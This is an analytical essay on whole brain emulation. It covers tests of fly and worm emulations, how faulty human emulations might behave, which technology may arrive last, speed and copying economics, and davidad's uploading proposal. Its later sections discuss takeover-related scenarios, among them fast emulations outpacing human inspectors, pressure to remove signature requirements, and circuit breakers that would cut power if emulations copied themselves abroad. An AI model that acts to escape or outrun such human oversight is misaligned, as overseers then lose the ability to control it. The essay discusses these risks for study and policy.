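A model's behaviour and neural activity can both look right even if the model doesn't copy any individual animal. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. It is controlled by an artificial neural network that researchers trained on the movements of real flies. Although making it didn't require copying a brain, it is probably a better imitation of a fly than Eon's.

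Memory would be a better test. Suppose researchers train one fly to avoid a smell and its sister to like it, then scan both brains and build an emulation of each by the same procedure. If each emulation reacts to the smell as its original did, without further training, the scans must have captured something the flies learned. A body model that already walks well couldn't produce this difference. None of the teams described above tried this.

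An emulation with fixed synapses could pass this test and still be unable to learn. To rule that out, researchers would have to teach the emulated fly about a second smell and test it again some days later. Zanichelli and colleagues rate how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years, separately from the complexity of its behaviour. No existing model scores highly on all of their measures.

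Copying an individual brain is a separate problem from simulating a typical one. In worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two individuals. The 1986 wiring diagram combined tissue from five worms, so even a perfect simulation of it would represent a typical worm rather than a particular one. This may not matter much for a worm, but a human emulation made this way would lack any particular person's memories and might have no coherent memories at all.

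### What a faulty human emulation might be like

Nobody has made even a bad human emulation, so descriptions of one are informed guesses. Its faults would depend on what the scan missed or what the modellers got wrong.

The crudest faulty emulations would hardly be minds. A healthy brain keeps excitation and inhibition in balance. If the modellers made inhibition slightly too weak, activity could spread until most of the network fired together, as in an epileptic seizure, and if they made it too strong, the network would fall silent. Engineers would have to fix either fault before the emulation could answer questions.

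A stable emulation might still have a badly impaired memory. If the scan recorded where every synapse was but measured their strengths badly, an emulated accountant might be able to speak and recognise objects without remembering her children or the tax code. If the strengths were right but the rules for changing them were missing, she might know the tax code and still forget each new client soon after the meeting. She might then be useful for short tasks, though it would be a cruel condition for a person to be in.

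An emulation could keep a person's memories but lose their personality. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin alter how whole regions of the brain respond, and most current models leave them out. An emulation without them might remember everything yet have no appetite, never tire, and take no interest in what it once loved. Its answers to factual questions could seem normal, but its family would quickly notice the change.

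How serious these problems are depends on whether the errors are random or all push the same way. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader expected imperfect emulations to work fairly well, because artificial neural networks tolerate added noise and the removal of many connections. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but a small error repeated across the whole brain does not. This second reader gave the example of LSD, which can transform a person's experience even though, by the reader's rough estimate, only about ten molecules reach the brain per synapse. The first reader answered that LSD also changes how small groups of neurons behave in a dish, so tests on small samples could catch such errors early.

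Repeated errors seem especially likely in human emulations because of how researchers plan to build them. Researchers can't record most of the neurons in a living person's brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then using scans to infer how neurons in larger brains behave. If human cells differed slightly from the animal cells studied, the same mistake would recur in billions of neurons.

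Animal emulations might not reveal the faults that would matter most in an emulated person, such as confused language or altered values. Researchers could check whether an emulated mouse still remembers a maze, but they couldn't ask it whether the world seems strange. So these faults may only appear in the first attempts to emulate a human.

Slow emulations would also be slow to repair. If one ran at a hundredth of human speed, observing a week of its life would take nearly two years. Engineers could look for seizures within hours, but would need years to learn whether its personality drifted from month to month.

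### How much warning the series would give

The series can work as a warning only if people can judge from one step how far away the next is. So far this has been difficult. Researchers mapped the worm's wiring 38 years before the fly's, but they still haven't emulated a worm. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that many fly neuroscientists had thought uploading a fly was decades away. These estimates may differ partly because they use different standards for success, since emulating a typical fly is easier than copying a particular one.

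Cost estimates have changed even faster than the science. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 to 300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 to 21 billion. Asimov Press now estimates about $100 million and five years for the whole job. The estimate is lower because swelling the tissue lets researchers use light microscopes, protein labels give each neuron its own colour, and AI does most of the checking. Nobody has tested this projection on a whole brain, but if it is right, someone relying on the 2023 estimate would expect up to twelve more years of notice than they will get.

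False alarms make real warnings harder to recognize. Millions of people saw the announcement that a fly had been uploaded, but probably far fewer read the technical rebuttal explaining what was missing. One reader of the rebuttal remarked that people had made the same claims about worms twelve years earlier. After several such episodes, officials might reasonably ignore the next announcement, even if it were true.

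A genuine mouse emulation would be convincing evidence that the method works in a mammal, but it might change very little outside laboratories. Drug companies might use it to test psychiatric treatments, and neuroscientists could run experiments on it that are impossible in a living mouse. But employers have no use for a mouse's mental work, so wages and economic output would change little in the following year. A government that waited for economic effects before acting would miss the warning.

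If the method also works on human brains, the remaining step may be mainly one of size. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000 to 2,800 times the roughly one exabyte needed for a mouse's. If costs rose in proportion, a human map would cost at least $200 billion, based on the price that Asimov Press projects for a mouse. The price per brain would probably fall with practice, but even if it didn't, a rich country could afford a map if it thought the project important enough.

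Such a project would be hard to hide. The 2023 plan for the mouse called for 20 electron microscopes running continuously for five years. A human brain has about 2,000 times as much tissue, so imaging one in the same time would take about 40,000 microscopes. Newer light microscopes should reduce that number, but anyone tracking equipment orders would still have a fair chance of noticing. Those orders would be a better warning than the mouse emulation, because they would show that somebody had decided to go ahead with a human brain.

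The step might also involve more than size. One reader of the rebuttal suggested that individual neurons become more interchangeable as brains grow, so the wiring matters more than the details of each cell. That would make scaling up easier, and the success of Shiu's simple model in the fly fits the idea. But another reader pointed out that some systems in large brains depend on relatively few neurons. A method that was slightly wrong about those cells could produce an emulated mouse that seems healthy but an emulated person who is badly impaired.

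The public would get the clearest warning if the method transferred badly from mice to people, because there could then be years of confused and forgetful human emulations, which would be much harder to ignore than emulated mice in a laboratory. If the method transfers cleanly, there may be few or no faulty human emulations, and the public would go directly from emulated mice to a working human mind.

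Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted human mind. A team that worked out how the mouse cortex learns, for example, could use the same rules in a machine of its own design without ever scanning a person. The animal emulations would then have been early signs of neuromorphic AI, whose starting level of ability isn't tied to that of any human.

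## Which technology comes last, and whether capability then jumps

Emulating a human brain requires good enough technology for scanning, translation and simulation, and two of these could be ready years before the third. Which one comes last affects how much notice people get before the first working emulation, and how many emulations can run once that technology is ready.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely computing, scanning and neuroscience are to be ready in each possible order. His model draws random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), the future price of computing, and the years that scanning and neuroscience will take. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies is ready. He ran the model 100,000 times. Emulation arrived before 2064 in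 half of the runs in which it arrived at all.

Computing power came last in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of computing prices, neuroscience came last in 51%, computing power in 32% and scanning in 17%. Swapping one dataset changed the shares so much that the exact figures seem unreliable. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected to the model's assumption that the price of computing would reach a permanent floor, by about 2040 in the version he read. Sandberg later added projections without a floor. The assumption matters because computers never became good enough for emulation in a fifth of the main runs. Without a floor, emulation would presumably arrive late in most of those runs, with computing power coming last.

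### If computing power comes last

Suppose that by 2045 researchers can scan a brain and model every kind of neuron in it, but a computer that runs the result in real time costs $1 billion. A government might buy one for prestige. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same emulation will need a $1 million machine twenty years later. Sandberg estimates that emulations start to compete economically with people at roughly that price. The emulation would be as able as a person from the start, but it would take two decades to affect the labour market.

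A poorer project could start in 2045 if it accepted a slow emulation. A $1 million machine would run the emulation at a thousandth of human speed, so eight hours of work would take about eleven months. Electricity might also be an obstacle. In most of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more electricity than the world now produces.

Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of smaller animals would already work while a human brain was still too large to run. People would also have time to get used to the first human emulations while these were still too expensive to employ.

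By the same reasoning, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer the sooner it happens, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If they are right, delaying emulation research to improve safety could make emulation more dangerous unless progress in computing slowed too. At the rate assumed above, after a ten-year delay the same money would pay for 32 times as many emulations on the first day.

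Expensive computing protects people only if those who want it have to pay for it. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. A $1 billion price would not stop a group that could run its emulations in other people's data centres without paying.

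Better software could also shorten the twenty years. If Hanson's early efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude reached a thousandfold, they would match two decades of cheaper hardware. So in this order, capability rises gradually only if engineers can't quickly find out how much detail the first emulation didn't need.

### If scanning comes last

In this case, fast computers and good models of neurons would already exist when the first brain was scanned. The first project to finish a scan could immediately run many copies of the same person. Sandberg warns that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations. For example, most of the world's emulated accountants might be copies of one person and share her habitual mistakes.

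In a 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital, published in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson said he found this order less threatening. He expected a large consortium to form and pay for the scan once it became cheap enough. Scanning is mostly engineering, so several parties could estimate the price in advance and agree to share the result. The prospect of a consortium is less reassuring if one of those parties is a government that wants emulations for military use, since it might prefer to pay for the whole scan itself.

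A scan would at least take time and leave visible traces. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the peak workforce for manufacturing and tissue processing at about 1,500 to 4,000 people, as many as one large factory employs. Finishing in three months would require about four times as many microscopes and workers. Chemical preparation would still take several weeks, however much money was spent.

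Progress in tracing the neurons in the images is less predictable. For the mapped sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take roughly 300 billion person-hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. Software is quickly reducing this work. Asimov Press reports that Google's PATHFINDER checks about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, although a whole human brain would take about 15 billion hours at that speed. If the images already existed and only tracing held up the project, better software could produce the wiring diagram without anyone ordering more microscopes, so outsiders would find the last step much harder to predict.

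### If the model of the neuron comes last

Suppose laboratories have already scanned thousands of brains and computers are cheap, but nobody can tell from a scan how strong each synapse is. If one team then found a way to do this, it could apply the method to every stored scan, and each might become a working mind without any brain being scanned again.

Hanson thought it would be more disruptive for modelling to come last than for scanning to, because it is harder to predict when the modelling will be done. Sandberg similarly warns of sudden breakthroughs after a long period in which the field seems to make no progress. Officials might have stopped paying attention by then.

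Such a discovery could also put one project ahead of its rivals. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that make competing firms more unequal. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. A single missing rule about neurons would be an extreme case. Scanning, by contrast, requires thousands of ordinary engineering improvements, many of which rivals could copy or buy.

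The worm is a small test of this case, because researchers have long had its wiring diagram and enough computing power to run simple models of its neurons. Those models have improved piece by piece, and no single insight has revealed how the cells behave. For the fly, a very simple rule for how neurons behave was enough to predict parts of the feeding and grooming circuits soon after researchers finished the wiring diagram. Neither result suggests that one discovery would turn a stored scan into a complete mind, though two small animals are weak evidence about people.

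Eckersley and Sandberg nevertheless see a possible advantage in scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. There would be more emulations at the start, which may be safer. They are less sure of this than that sooner is safer, and say it depends more on the scenario. Presumably, the benefit is that one person's values are less likely to dominate if the first emulations are copies of 10,000 different people than if they are all copies of one.

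Hanson thought this order was the most disruptive, but the two views are compatible. He was concerned about when the modelling would succeed, while the size of the first population affects what happens afterwards. Ownership also matters, because a company that owned all 10,000 scans could run only the people it found useful, and the variety among the scans would then not protect anyone.

### Which technology looks furthest behind

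*How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* calls computing power the most straightforward part of brain emulation. It cites a best estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain, which a single high-end graphics processor could perform in 2023. That estimate assumes that most of the brain's computation happens at its synapses. If an emulation had to track the chemistry at the Roadmap's level 6, it would need about ten billion such processors, and hardware might well be the last technology to arrive.

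The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that many neuroscientists think mapping all the brain's circuits and understanding their functions is beyond current technology and computing power. Sandberg may also have been too optimistic about hardware, because his model counts only processing. He expected sufficient memory many years before sufficient processing power, but memory now looks like the tighter limit.

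Even so, the model of the neuron seems most likely to come last, unless emulation needs very fine detail. Scanning costs have fallen quickly, and supercomputers can already run crude networks as large as a human brain, but nobody can reliably infer what a neuron does from its shape. This weakens the gradual version of the argument, which is strongest when computing power comes last.

### Why a nearly right emulation may be worthless

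Hanson usually argued that no single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. In the 2011 debate he volunteered emulation as a possible exception. "If you get it almost right, you just don't have something that works," he said, whereas a successful emulation would work as well as any person. Hanson agreed when Yudkowsky restated this as a sharp threshold, where the technology improves smoothly but the emulation's performance jumps at some point.

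Hanson compared emulation to an alien signal that is noise until somebody finds the code, after which the aliens' technological secrets arrive very quickly. Yudkowsky compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't get you 90% of the person you are calling. A laboratory that spent one more year on its scanner than its rivals might therefore have a working emulation while they had nothing, even though their equipment was nearly the same.

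Smooth progress could produce such a jump. Suppose an emulation works only if its makers get 50 independent features of the brain right. If they have a 90% chance of getting each one right, the emulation has about a 0.5% chance of working. At 99% per feature the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. The public would see a long series of failures and then a fairly sudden success, but the engineers would have more warning because they could measure each feature separately.

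The calculation assumes that every feature is essential, which may be wrong. People often survive strokes with some abilities damaged and others intact. If emulations failed the same way, getting 45 of the 50 features right would produce an impaired person instead of noise. The telephone comparison fits errors that disrupt the whole brain, such as too little inhibition everywhere, much better than it fits the loss of one ability.

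Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* raises the objection that people usually make a "crappy version" of something before they make a good one, and asks whether emulation would be different. The first cars broke down constantly but could still carry people. An early emulation might similarly answer simple questions but forget each conversation within an hour. If employers had any use for it, the technology would start to gain value before it could produce a faithful copy of a brain.

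Emulations of parts of a brain could also be valuable on their own. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the concern that others could exploit partial emulations, and the possibility that a group will crack important brain algorithms before anyone has a complete emulation. Useful neuromorphic AI might then arrive gradually. The jump would be limited to faithful copies of particular people, because their memories and skills come from the scan and can't be reconstructed from general principles.

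### From a working emulation to one that sells

A sudden success in the laboratory need not change the economy suddenly. In 2008 Hanson expected the first sane emulation to be too expensive to sell. Its makers would look for ways to simplify it, checking each time that it stayed sane. They would start selling emulations once running one cost substantially less than the wages of somebody they could scan.

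Suppose the first emulated accountant costs $10 million a year to run and a human accountant earns $100,000. The emulation's cost would have to fall a hundredfold before replacing the human saved money. If it halved every two years, this would take about thirteen years. Even then, the company offering emulations would need regulators' approval and would have to learn how to sell them, and its customers would have to reorganise their workplaces to use them.

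Hanson thought the leading project's rivals would be only about a year behind when it first succeeded. He expected fierce competition and leaks of information. The first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one, and another firm might be the first to make them very cheap. He thought success would depend on thousands of small production details and on relations with suppliers and regulators, as well as on scientific insight. The leader could earn trillions of dollars more than its rivals, or make its country as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could take over the world.

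Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He said the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but did better against the Nazis. On this view, leakage depends heavily on whether the staff believe in the project, so rivals would find it harder to get secrets from a leader that chose its staff for loyalty.

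Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour doing emulation research in the open, with free software, which would leave rivals with much less to catch up on. But they say openness may be more dangerous than secrecy if people can't secure the computers that run emulations, because anyone who stole computing time would already have the software.

Whether a year's lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. In the 2011 debate, Hanson pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. Such an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a project with expensive computing would not gain enormous economic power immediately, even if it crossed the threshold first.

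Hanson's prediction that costs will fall slowly therefore depends on how much the first emulations cost. If computing is already cheap when someone finds the missing model of the neuron, the first sane emulation might cost less than a human worker from the start. Regulation and sales would still take time, but a government or company that used the emulations itself could avoid both delays. Hanson thought computing would more likely still be expensive, but that forecast looks weaker now that the model of the neuron seems likely to come last.

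### A sharper arrival with a lower ceiling

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace objects to the expectation of a gentle takeoff. She argues that technologies almost always improve fairly smoothly because people design them step by step, but that emulation would be unusual because its makers would be "stealing" a finished technology. She imagines an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Human lock-picking tools improve gradually for years without producing any nanotechnology, until one day the lock opens and people have everything inside.

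A commenter thought the comparison apt but saw more of a continuum. Researchers can borrow a few principles from the brain, imitate some of its features or copy it in detail, and the better they understand it, the less computing power a copy would need. This objection is reasonable if the valuable part of a brain is general knowledge about intelligence, which neuroscientists can extract a little at a time. It is weaker if the valuable part is one person's lifetime of skills, since researchers could learn how cortex works in general without learning what an accountant knows about tax.

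Grace also found it odd that people expect a jump from both brain emulations and designed AI, for entirely different reasons. She wondered whether this was a coincidence or she was overstating how smooth progress normally is.

Her analogy also suggests a limit to the jump, because opening the lock gives people only what is behind it, in this case a human mind. The first emulation of an accountant might appear with almost no useful predecessors and still be no better at accounting than the accountant who was scanned. Designers of de novo AI have no finished mind to copy, so they may have to go through many poor versions first, but their first success isn't tied to the ability of a particular person. Emulation could therefore arrive more suddenly than de novo AI and still have a lower ceiling at the start.

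## Running an emulated mind faster than a brain

On a fast enough computer, an emulated accountant could finish a year's work in an afternoon without any change to her mind. Premise 3 of the argument for a slower takeoff is that these speedups would come gradually as hardware improves. Whether they would depends on what limits an emulation's speed and how much speed a rich project could buy at once.

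### What limits the speed

A living brain's speed is limited by its nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and its neurons, which usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react to their inputs. An emulation reproduces these delays in simulated time, and a computer might take a second or a microsecond to simulate 20 milliseconds. If it simulates each second of brain activity in a thousandth of a second, the emulation thinks a thousand times faster than the original person, with the same pattern of activity.

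One obvious limit on an emulation's speed is the number of operations its hardware can perform each second. The Roadmap estimates that a level 4 emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations for each simulated second, so a machine that performs 10²¹ operations a second would have enough processing power to run it at a thousand times real time.

But processors also have to fetch the data they work on. Suppose a chip takes 20 milliseconds to read through its memory once, and the model has to consult every synapse 50 times per simulated second. Those reads take a full second, so the chip can't run its part of the brain faster than real time, however quickly it does arithmetic. Inefficient software can slow a real simulation further, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn.

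Spreading a brain over more chips can make a single emulation faster, up to a point. If a project doubles the number of chips, each one holds half as many synapses and can read through them in half the time. The work can be divided this way because billions of neurons act at once, and each one depends only on the signals that reach it.

Adding processors can't speed up an emulated mind indefinitely, because the brain's state at each moment depends on its state just before. One group of processors can't simulate Tuesday while another is still simulating Monday. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains that every computation has a critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and adding processors can't shorten it. As a project adds chips, each has less work to do per step, until the chips spend most of their time waiting for signals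 from one another. After that, only faster chips or faster links will speed up the individual mind, though the extra chips could still run more copies of it.

The distance between chips also limits an emulation's speed. Suppose the hardware fills a hall 100 metres long. Optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so a signal crosses the hall in about half a microsecond. If signals between distant parts of the brain normally take ten milliseconds, the fibre alone limits the emulation to about 20,000 times human speed. If switches along the way raise the delay to five microseconds, the limit falls to 2,000 times. Because the speed of light is fixed, a much faster emulation would need a physically smaller machine.

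### From five times human speed to a million

Hanson thinks the eventual speed limit is very high. *Scales*, a chapter of his book about a society of emulations, notes that the fastest electronic circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs 10,000 such cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it finishes in 15 billionths of a second, over a million times faster than the neuron. This calculation assumes both the 10,000 figure and enough circuits to handle all the neurons at once. Hanson adds that the economical speed would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

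Speed estimates based on existing chips are much lower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors equivalent to the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. The emulation would run at up to about five times human speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000, far more than almost any employer pays a person per hour.

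These estimates are compatible, because Hanson estimates what circuits could do in a machine specialised for emulation. But engineers can't design that machine until they know which details of the neuron it must compute. If the model of the neuron is the last technology to arrive, the first emulations will probably run on general-purpose chips, and much faster emulations will require new hardware that takes some years to develop.

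### What a faster mind would cost

Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, at least between a millionth and a million times human speed. Doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware and energy per calendar hour but also yields twice as much thought. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $100,000 a year to run at human speed. At a thousand times that speed, she costs $100 million a year and does a thousand years of work, so each year of work still costs $100,000.

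Cost stops being proportional to speed at very high and very low speeds. In a blog post, *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that above about a million times human speed, making an emulation 1% faster would raise its cost by more than 1%. The extra cost would keep growing as the speed approached a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulation's speed halves the processing it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves very little.

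By the same reasoning, owners have an incentive to run emulations fast. If memory is expensive and processing is cheap, running an emulation twice as fast costs much less than twice as much. Memory capacity already looks like a tighter limit than processing power, so the cheapest way to use an early emulation may be to run it as fast as the links between its chips allow.

Hanson nevertheless expects a typical speed of a thousand times human, not a million, partly because people at work have to talk to each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back. At a thousand times human speed, this feels like a tenth of a second, which is about the longest delay people can tolerate in conversation. At a million times human speed, two speakers would have to be within 15 metres of each other to keep the delay that short. He expects managers and programmers to run faster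 than most, and suggests that one very fast emulation might write an entire large program alone because it would then have nobody to coordinate with.

If cost is proportional to speed, a project can switch to running fewer emulations faster at any time. A company with enough hardware for a thousand emulated accountants at human speed could instead run one of them a thousand times faster, provided the links within its hardware were good enough. Premise 3 is weak here because, although hardware still limits the total amount of thinking, a rich project wouldn't have to wait for better hardware before concentrating that thinking in a few very fast minds.

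### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Bostrom calls an emulation running on fast hardware the simplest example of a speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

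The physical world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. At ten thousand times human speed, a one-metre fall would actually seem to take about an hour and a quarter. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks a fast mind could partly avoid this slowness by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

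Grace, who wrote the summary, compares a fast mind with a group. She suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed could find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the time that web pages take to load. If a page takes half a second, someone running at a thousand times human speed waits what feels like eight minutes. Tasks that look like pure thinking often include waiting for something else.

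### What a four-year lead is worth

Salamon hopes that a leading project could use fast emulations to gain time for safety work. Her example is the nuclear bomb, which she says the United States built four years before any other country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and enough hardware to run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, four years would give them 4,000 years of thought. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400 years.

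The arithmetic is correct for thinking, but most projects involve more than that. Let *w* be the share of a project's time spent on things nobody can hurry, such as waiting for cells to grow, and let *s* be the speed of the minds working on it, relative to a human brain. The project then takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s* of its original time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The table shows how many times faster a project would finish.

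| Share of time that nobody can hurry | Minds 10 times faster | Minds 1,000 times faster | Minds 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A research programme might need 40 years at human speed, with 10% of that time spent on experiments that can't go any faster. At a thousand times human speed, the 36 years of thinking would take 13 days, but the experiments would still take four years. Making the researchers a thousand times faster again would save less than two weeks. With this bottleneck, Salamon's lead would be worth about 40 years of ordinary research instead of 4,000, which is still a very large lead.

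Fast researchers probably wouldn't keep the same mix of work, though. With a century to plan each experiment, they might find that half were unnecessary and finish in two years instead of four. They could also run experiments at the same time if none depended on another's result. But they couldn't deduce the result of a measurement without someone making it. Sandberg similarly points out that nobody can rationally make a decision before getting the information it depends on, however fast the computer is.

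AI experiments run on computers, which Salamon points out would seem slower to emulations. If training an AI system takes a month, an emulated researcher at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of about 83 years. Emulated researchers would therefore speed up work on the theory of AI much more than work that depends on large training runs. Salamon counts the slower computers as an advantage because they would help emulations keep track of the AI programs they were testing. She mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, and says the drop would stop for emulations whose own speed rose along with their computers.

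A mind might also wear out. Hanson expects people to become less flexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. At a thousand times human speed, 300 years pass in less than four months. Salamon's 4,000 years would then span a dozen or more careers, and each new researcher would begin by learning what the previous one had discovered.

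### davidad's proposal

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, proposed a way to emulate human brains before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is an online dialogue about the plan between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob. The organiser saw the plan as an alternative to slowing AI down or raising the productivity of alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI does what people intend. A project would instead emulate those researchers and "simply" run them faster.

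Most of the dialogue is about scanning. davidad's method swells the brain to eleven times its length in each direction, giving 1.9 cubic metres of tissue to image. Imaging it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-ray imaging might reduce the cost to $3 billion, but it would show much less about which proteins are in the neurons' membranes. davidad thought it about 70% likely that these proteins would be an obstacle.

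The objections about speed came from readers in the comments. One argued that an emulation would be too expensive to run even at a modest speed. The reader took the hardware needed to run the language model GPT-4 and multiplied it by 1,000, because a brain has more synapses than the model has adjustable numbers. The reader then multiplied by further factors for the variety of synapses (2), continuous learning (5), the complexity of each synapse (2), slow memory and links (10), and a simulated body and surroundings (1.5). The combined factor is 300,000, so the reader's estimate came to 1.2 million A100 processors, costing $30 billion, for one emulation that talks about as fast as GPT-4 did.

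Another reader replied that a brain has only 100 to 200 times as many synapses as GPT-4 has parameters, and the critic admitted being wrong by a factor of ten. The corrected estimate is about 120,000 A100s and $3 billion. An H100 does roughly three times as many operations a second as an A100, so that equals about 40,000 H100s, the top of the range in the more recent memo. The agreement may be partly luck, because several of the factors are guesses.

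The critic's reasons for expecting slow links are more persuasive than the exact total. A language model works in layers, and each layer passes a fairly compact result to the next, so engineers can divide the model between processors at the boundaries between layers. A brain has no such boundaries, so a great many signals have to cross between processors wherever engineers divide it.

A third reader assumed that all the world's processors together performed about 10²² operations a second. At that capacity, they could run fewer than 10,000 emulations at level 4, or at most one at level 5. At a thousand times human speed, they could run fewer than ten emulated researchers at level 4.

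Other readers doubted that speed would help. davidad himself said that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One reader thought an emulation of a brilliant student, scanned just before a mathematics exam, might still do well in it. Another replied that the student had become brilliant over months of study, and an emulation that couldn't learn that way would never produce original research. If so, running it a thousand times faster would produce many short stretches of good work but no long train of thought. davidad thought this might be enough if people could break large problems into small independent pieces, but he was very unsure that they could.

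The readers also disagreed about whether ordinary human minds were good enough to solve the alignment problem. One thought a community of alignment researchers could solve it in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another expected the same community to choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution", after which AI would kill everyone. The second reader thought emulation could still help, but mainly by letting people upgrade the researchers. If the problem needs better minds, more time won't solve it, and the plan's value depends on improving the researchers' minds.

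davidad ended up agreeing that the plan wasn't enough. He wrote in the comments that even emulations that could learn wouldn't save the world, in his view, and that this was partly why he no longer worked on uploading.

### How much time other people would have

The easiest way for a human-level mind to produce a fast takeoff is to run faster than a brain. Sandberg explains that Bostrom classifies takeoffs by comparing how long they last with the time people need to make decisions. In a slow takeoff, society can respond with considered policies, while a fast one is over before anyone can decide anything. On this definition, an emulation could take part in a fast takeoff without being any cleverer than the person it was copied from.

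The speed of the takeoff would depend on what the emulations do. Looking for security flaws in software involves relatively little waiting. If a hospital takes a week to install a repair, an attacker running at a thousand times human speed has the equivalent of about 19 years to exploit the flaw. Someone designing a new drug gains much less from running faster, because patients in a trial still respond to treatment at the usual rate. A chip factory also takes years to build. A society of fast emulations might therefore be far ahead of everyone else in mathematics, software and strategy while its factories and hospitals remained much like today's.

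Speed can also give people more time, if the fast minds are on their side. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about half an hour to travel between Moscow and Washington, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. In those five minutes, an emulated adviser running at a thousand times human speed could study the warning for the equivalent of three and a half days, though the president would still have less than five minutes to read the advice.

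Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in any conversation sets the pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. If a company of emulations running at a thousand times human speed had to wait for a human inspector's signature, it would lose nearly two years of subjective time whenever the inspector went home for sixteen hours. Its owners would have a strong incentive to ask for fewer signature requirements.

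Governments could prepare some responses in advance, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. A similar rule might cut power to a data centre if its emulations tried to copy themselves to another country. But such rules work only in situations their designers foresaw, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security. The alternative is to employ emulated inspectors who run as fast as the company's emulations, but then the public has to trust the inspectors.

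## Copying one mind many times

Today, a hospital group that needs a thousand surgeons has to find a thousand people, each with a decade or more of training. With an emulated surgeon, it would pay for the training once and copy the result. It could also fill all thousand posts with copies of the best surgeon in the country, who can now operate on only a few hundred patients a year.

Copying would be even more useful combined with speed. In comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson's 2008 post about an economy of emulations, Shulman described an emulation that learns a field very quickly and then splits into a team. In the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then becoming a million copies that each run a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether these copies would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month,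 in which they would do about 83 million years of work. He asked the same about a million copies of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, and wondered how many people like him had ever worked on AI. Von Neumann died in 1957, so he is only an example of the kind of researcher a project would want to scan.

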